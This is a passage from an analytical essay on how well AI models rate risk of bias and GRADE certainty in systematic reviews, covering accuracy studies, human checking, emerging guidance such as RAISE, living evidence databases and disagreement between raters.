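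Human ratings aren't a firm standard either. Gandhi and colleagues' panel agreed with the review authors on 27 of 50 trials (54%) and with ChatGPT-o3 on 23. Rose and colleagues cite earlier estimates of agreement between people that range from 16% to 81%. Lai and colleagues examined 74 disagreements between o3-mini-high and Cochrane's reviewers, and in 55 of them the model had picked out the same facts but interpreted them differently.

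### Following the rules of the instrument

Some mistakes are easier to identify because they break the instrument's own rules. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for such mistakes. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly chose which RoB 2 questions to answer and which to skip 98.9% of the time. In 87.6% of cases, its rating for an area matched the one its own answers implied. But only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent throughout.

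Much of this drop, which Huang, Tang and colleagues call catastrophic, comes from requiring all five areas to be consistent at once. If each area has an 87.6% chance of being consistent, independently of the others, all five will be consistent only 52% of the time. A simple remedy is to have the model answer the questions and an ordinary program apply the rules, which improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model.

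They also call 32% to 48% of ratings "blind guesses", meaning the rating was right but the model's supporting quotation didn't closely match the one experts had chosen. That label is too harsh, because with the loosest matching rule they tried, the share for Gemini 3 Flash fell from 46% to 3%, so most of its quotations overlapped at least a little with the experts'. More worryingly, when the quotations did match closely, the models still gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases. Pradhan and Goley found a similar gap between noticing a flaw and acting on it.

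AI tools seem to have more trouble with observational studies than with trials. In Clark and colleagues' review, error rates were 10% to 15% for trials and 40% to 56% for other studies. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a GPT model matched people's overall rating of non-randomised studies only 23% of the time. An AI tool that cites web pages will find far more surveys and observational studies than randomised trials, so it would often be grading the evidence that models judge least accurately.

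People can catch some of the mistakes. Li, Chen and colleagues gave two clinicians TRoB-1's ratings, each with a supporting quotation, and asked them to check every one. One clinician corrected 13 wrong ratings and the other corrected 18, and neither changed a right rating to a wrong one. Their corrections raised accuracy to 82.0% and 84.5%, respectively. But the clinicians didn't also rate the trials without the tool, so we can't tell from this study whether using it made them more accurate.

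### Automating the whole grade

Fewer researchers have tried to automate GRADE itself. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a program that applies an adapted version. Its grades matched those of human raters 63.2% of the time on 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44. URSE was 97% accurate on imprecision, which it judged by counting participants, but only 73% accurate on risk of bias.

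The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the system, is developing an official tool called GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version that follows explicit decision rules and a plan to add generative AI later. In *GRADE Meets AI*, Guyatt (2026) expects people to remain heavily involved. Reviewers would still have to specify the exact question, the smallest effect that matters to patients and the point at which flawed studies dominate the evidence. The AI would have to justify its main decisions so that reviewers could check them.

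*GUIDE* (2026) describes a system for writing clinical guidelines in which two AI agents grade the evidence separately and a human expert steps in when they disagree. This saves the expert's time, but if both agents made the same mistake, it would go unnoticed. Such mistakes are probably common, since Kohli found that the errors of different models are strongly correlated.

### Rules for AI-assisted reviews

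Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for evidence reviews, published a joint position in November 2025 endorsing an approach called Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). Reviewers remain responsible for whatever an AI tool produces and must test the tool before relying on it, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, a co-author, says this means testing the tool for the specific review. The researcher Farhad Shokraneh objects that the guidance sets out what to do but not how to do it.

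*Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, a published review, used four AI systems to rate each trial's risk of bias before people reviewed the results. The review didn't measure how well the systems agreed. All four ran on models from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one, Claude Opus 4.5, also reconciled the ratings, including its own. Similar ratings from these four systems would be much weaker evidence than similar ratings from four independent raters.

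Reviewers who want to follow RAISE have little research to guide their choice of tool. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026) found 222 studies of such tools. Only nine reported effects on time or workload, and few tested a tool during a real review. Yet *Large language models for systematic reviews* (2026) reports that researchers often describe the models as nearly ready for practical use.

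Ribeiro, Nepomuceno and Pessoa propose an AI extension to PRISMA, the standard checklist for reporting a systematic review. Review authors would have to describe how they used AI and how people supervised it. Ribeiro and colleagues also want PROSPERO, a registry where reviewers record their plans in advance, to collect more information. These changes would help readers decide whether to trust an AI-assisted grade, but wouldn't make the grade more accurate.

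### Reviews that update themselves

A grade can also go out of date, for instance when a journal retracts one of the studies behind it. According to the Conservation Research Institute in Cambridge, some systematic reviews unknowingly cite retracted papers, and most of these reviews remain uncorrected a year after someone notifies their authors.

In a 2025 comment in *Nature*, researchers including members of the institute proposed a network of "living evidence databases" to defend against AI-generated fake papers. Each database would continuously collect and screen new studies, remove compromised ones and recalculate the results, with people supervising the AI. One co-author explains in *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?* that governments could run their own databases, so shutting one down would not erase the whole record.

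Lai and colleagues made one such update by hand. A journal retracted one of their 29 trials after they had finished, so they removed it and recalculated the model's accuracy, which fell from 73.1% to 72.9% in the first round of ratings. A living database would make such corrections automatically, but only after somebody had noticed the problem, and journals can be slow to retract papers, as *Cureus* was with its bixonimania article. Figures already copied from the database into other documents would also stay out of date unless those documents' authors checked for updates.

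### Preprints and other rough labels

Peer review isn't among GRADE's criteria, so a well-run trial starts at high certainty even if it has appeared only as a preprint. An AI tool could more easily follow a rule that ranks journals above preprints and preprints above company websites, but publication in a journal doesn't guarantee a thorough check. Most of the fabricated references in Zhao and colleagues' sample of preprints remained after journal publication, though this doesn't show how often preprints' findings hold up.

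Labels are even less useful for company pages. A report can cite Acme's website for its prices without a grade, but a rater has to look at Acme's data to grade a claim about what the software does for customers.

GRADE starts with study design, rating trials as high certainty and observational studies as low, but it allows exceptions. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, with no comparison group. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 went to hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. These events are so rare in people who haven't had the procedure that the study provides high-certainty evidence of colonoscopy's harms.

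### When raters disagree

GRADE's critics can point out that two careful raters may grade the same evidence differently. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues report that in trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. A rater who thinks the smallest reduction that matters is 5 deaths per 1,000 would leave the rating unchanged, because the whole interval lies above 5. A rater who sets that threshold at 10 would lower the rating by one level, because the true effect could be too small to matter. If the trials have no other problems, the first rater may write that the drugs reduce deaths by an important amount, and the second only that they probably do.

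Raters also disagree about when a study counts as flawed. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues mention three reviews with different thresholds for giving a study a high overall risk of bias: at least one serious problem, two out of seven, and three out of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and more than two questionable, but accept that no definitive threshold exists. They ask raters to state and explain their choice, so that readers who disagree can work out what the grade would have been under a different threshold.

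A one-level disagreement, such as whether to write "reduces" or "probably reduces", is also small compared with the errors that grading could prevent. In Acme's chain, a finding with very low certainty became an unqualified statement, a jump of three levels.

A reader's letter to the BMJ, *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, raises a different objection, that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. This is a real risk because writers can copy a phrase such as "moderate-certainty evidence" from one document to the next as easily as a percentage. If they leave out the reasons for the grade, readers can't tell whether the rater was careful.

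### Claims with no study to grade

GRADE works best for evidence about the effects of treatments, but many statistics in AI-written reports don't measure an effect. *Complications and risk factors of endoscopic third ventriculostomy*, a review of a brain operation, ruled out GRADE because most of its studies only reported how often the operation succeeded or caused complications. "68% of companies" and "95% of organisations" also only measure how common something is.

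*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods for dividing work among AI models, shows one way to adapt the system. It started descriptive findings, such as how 2,289 studies fall into categories, at high certainty. It started claims that one method performs better than another at low certainty, and all of them ended at low or very low. On the same principle, "34 of the 50 customers who replied thought the software may have helped" could start at high and "automation reduces billing errors" at low.

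This adaptation separates what a survey found from what people conclude from it, which Acme's chain failed to do. But the paper applies it to its own findings, and it still requires a description of how the data was collected. Many marketing pages give a percentage without one, so a rater has nothing to grade. The 95% figure has much the same problem, as Werbach found.
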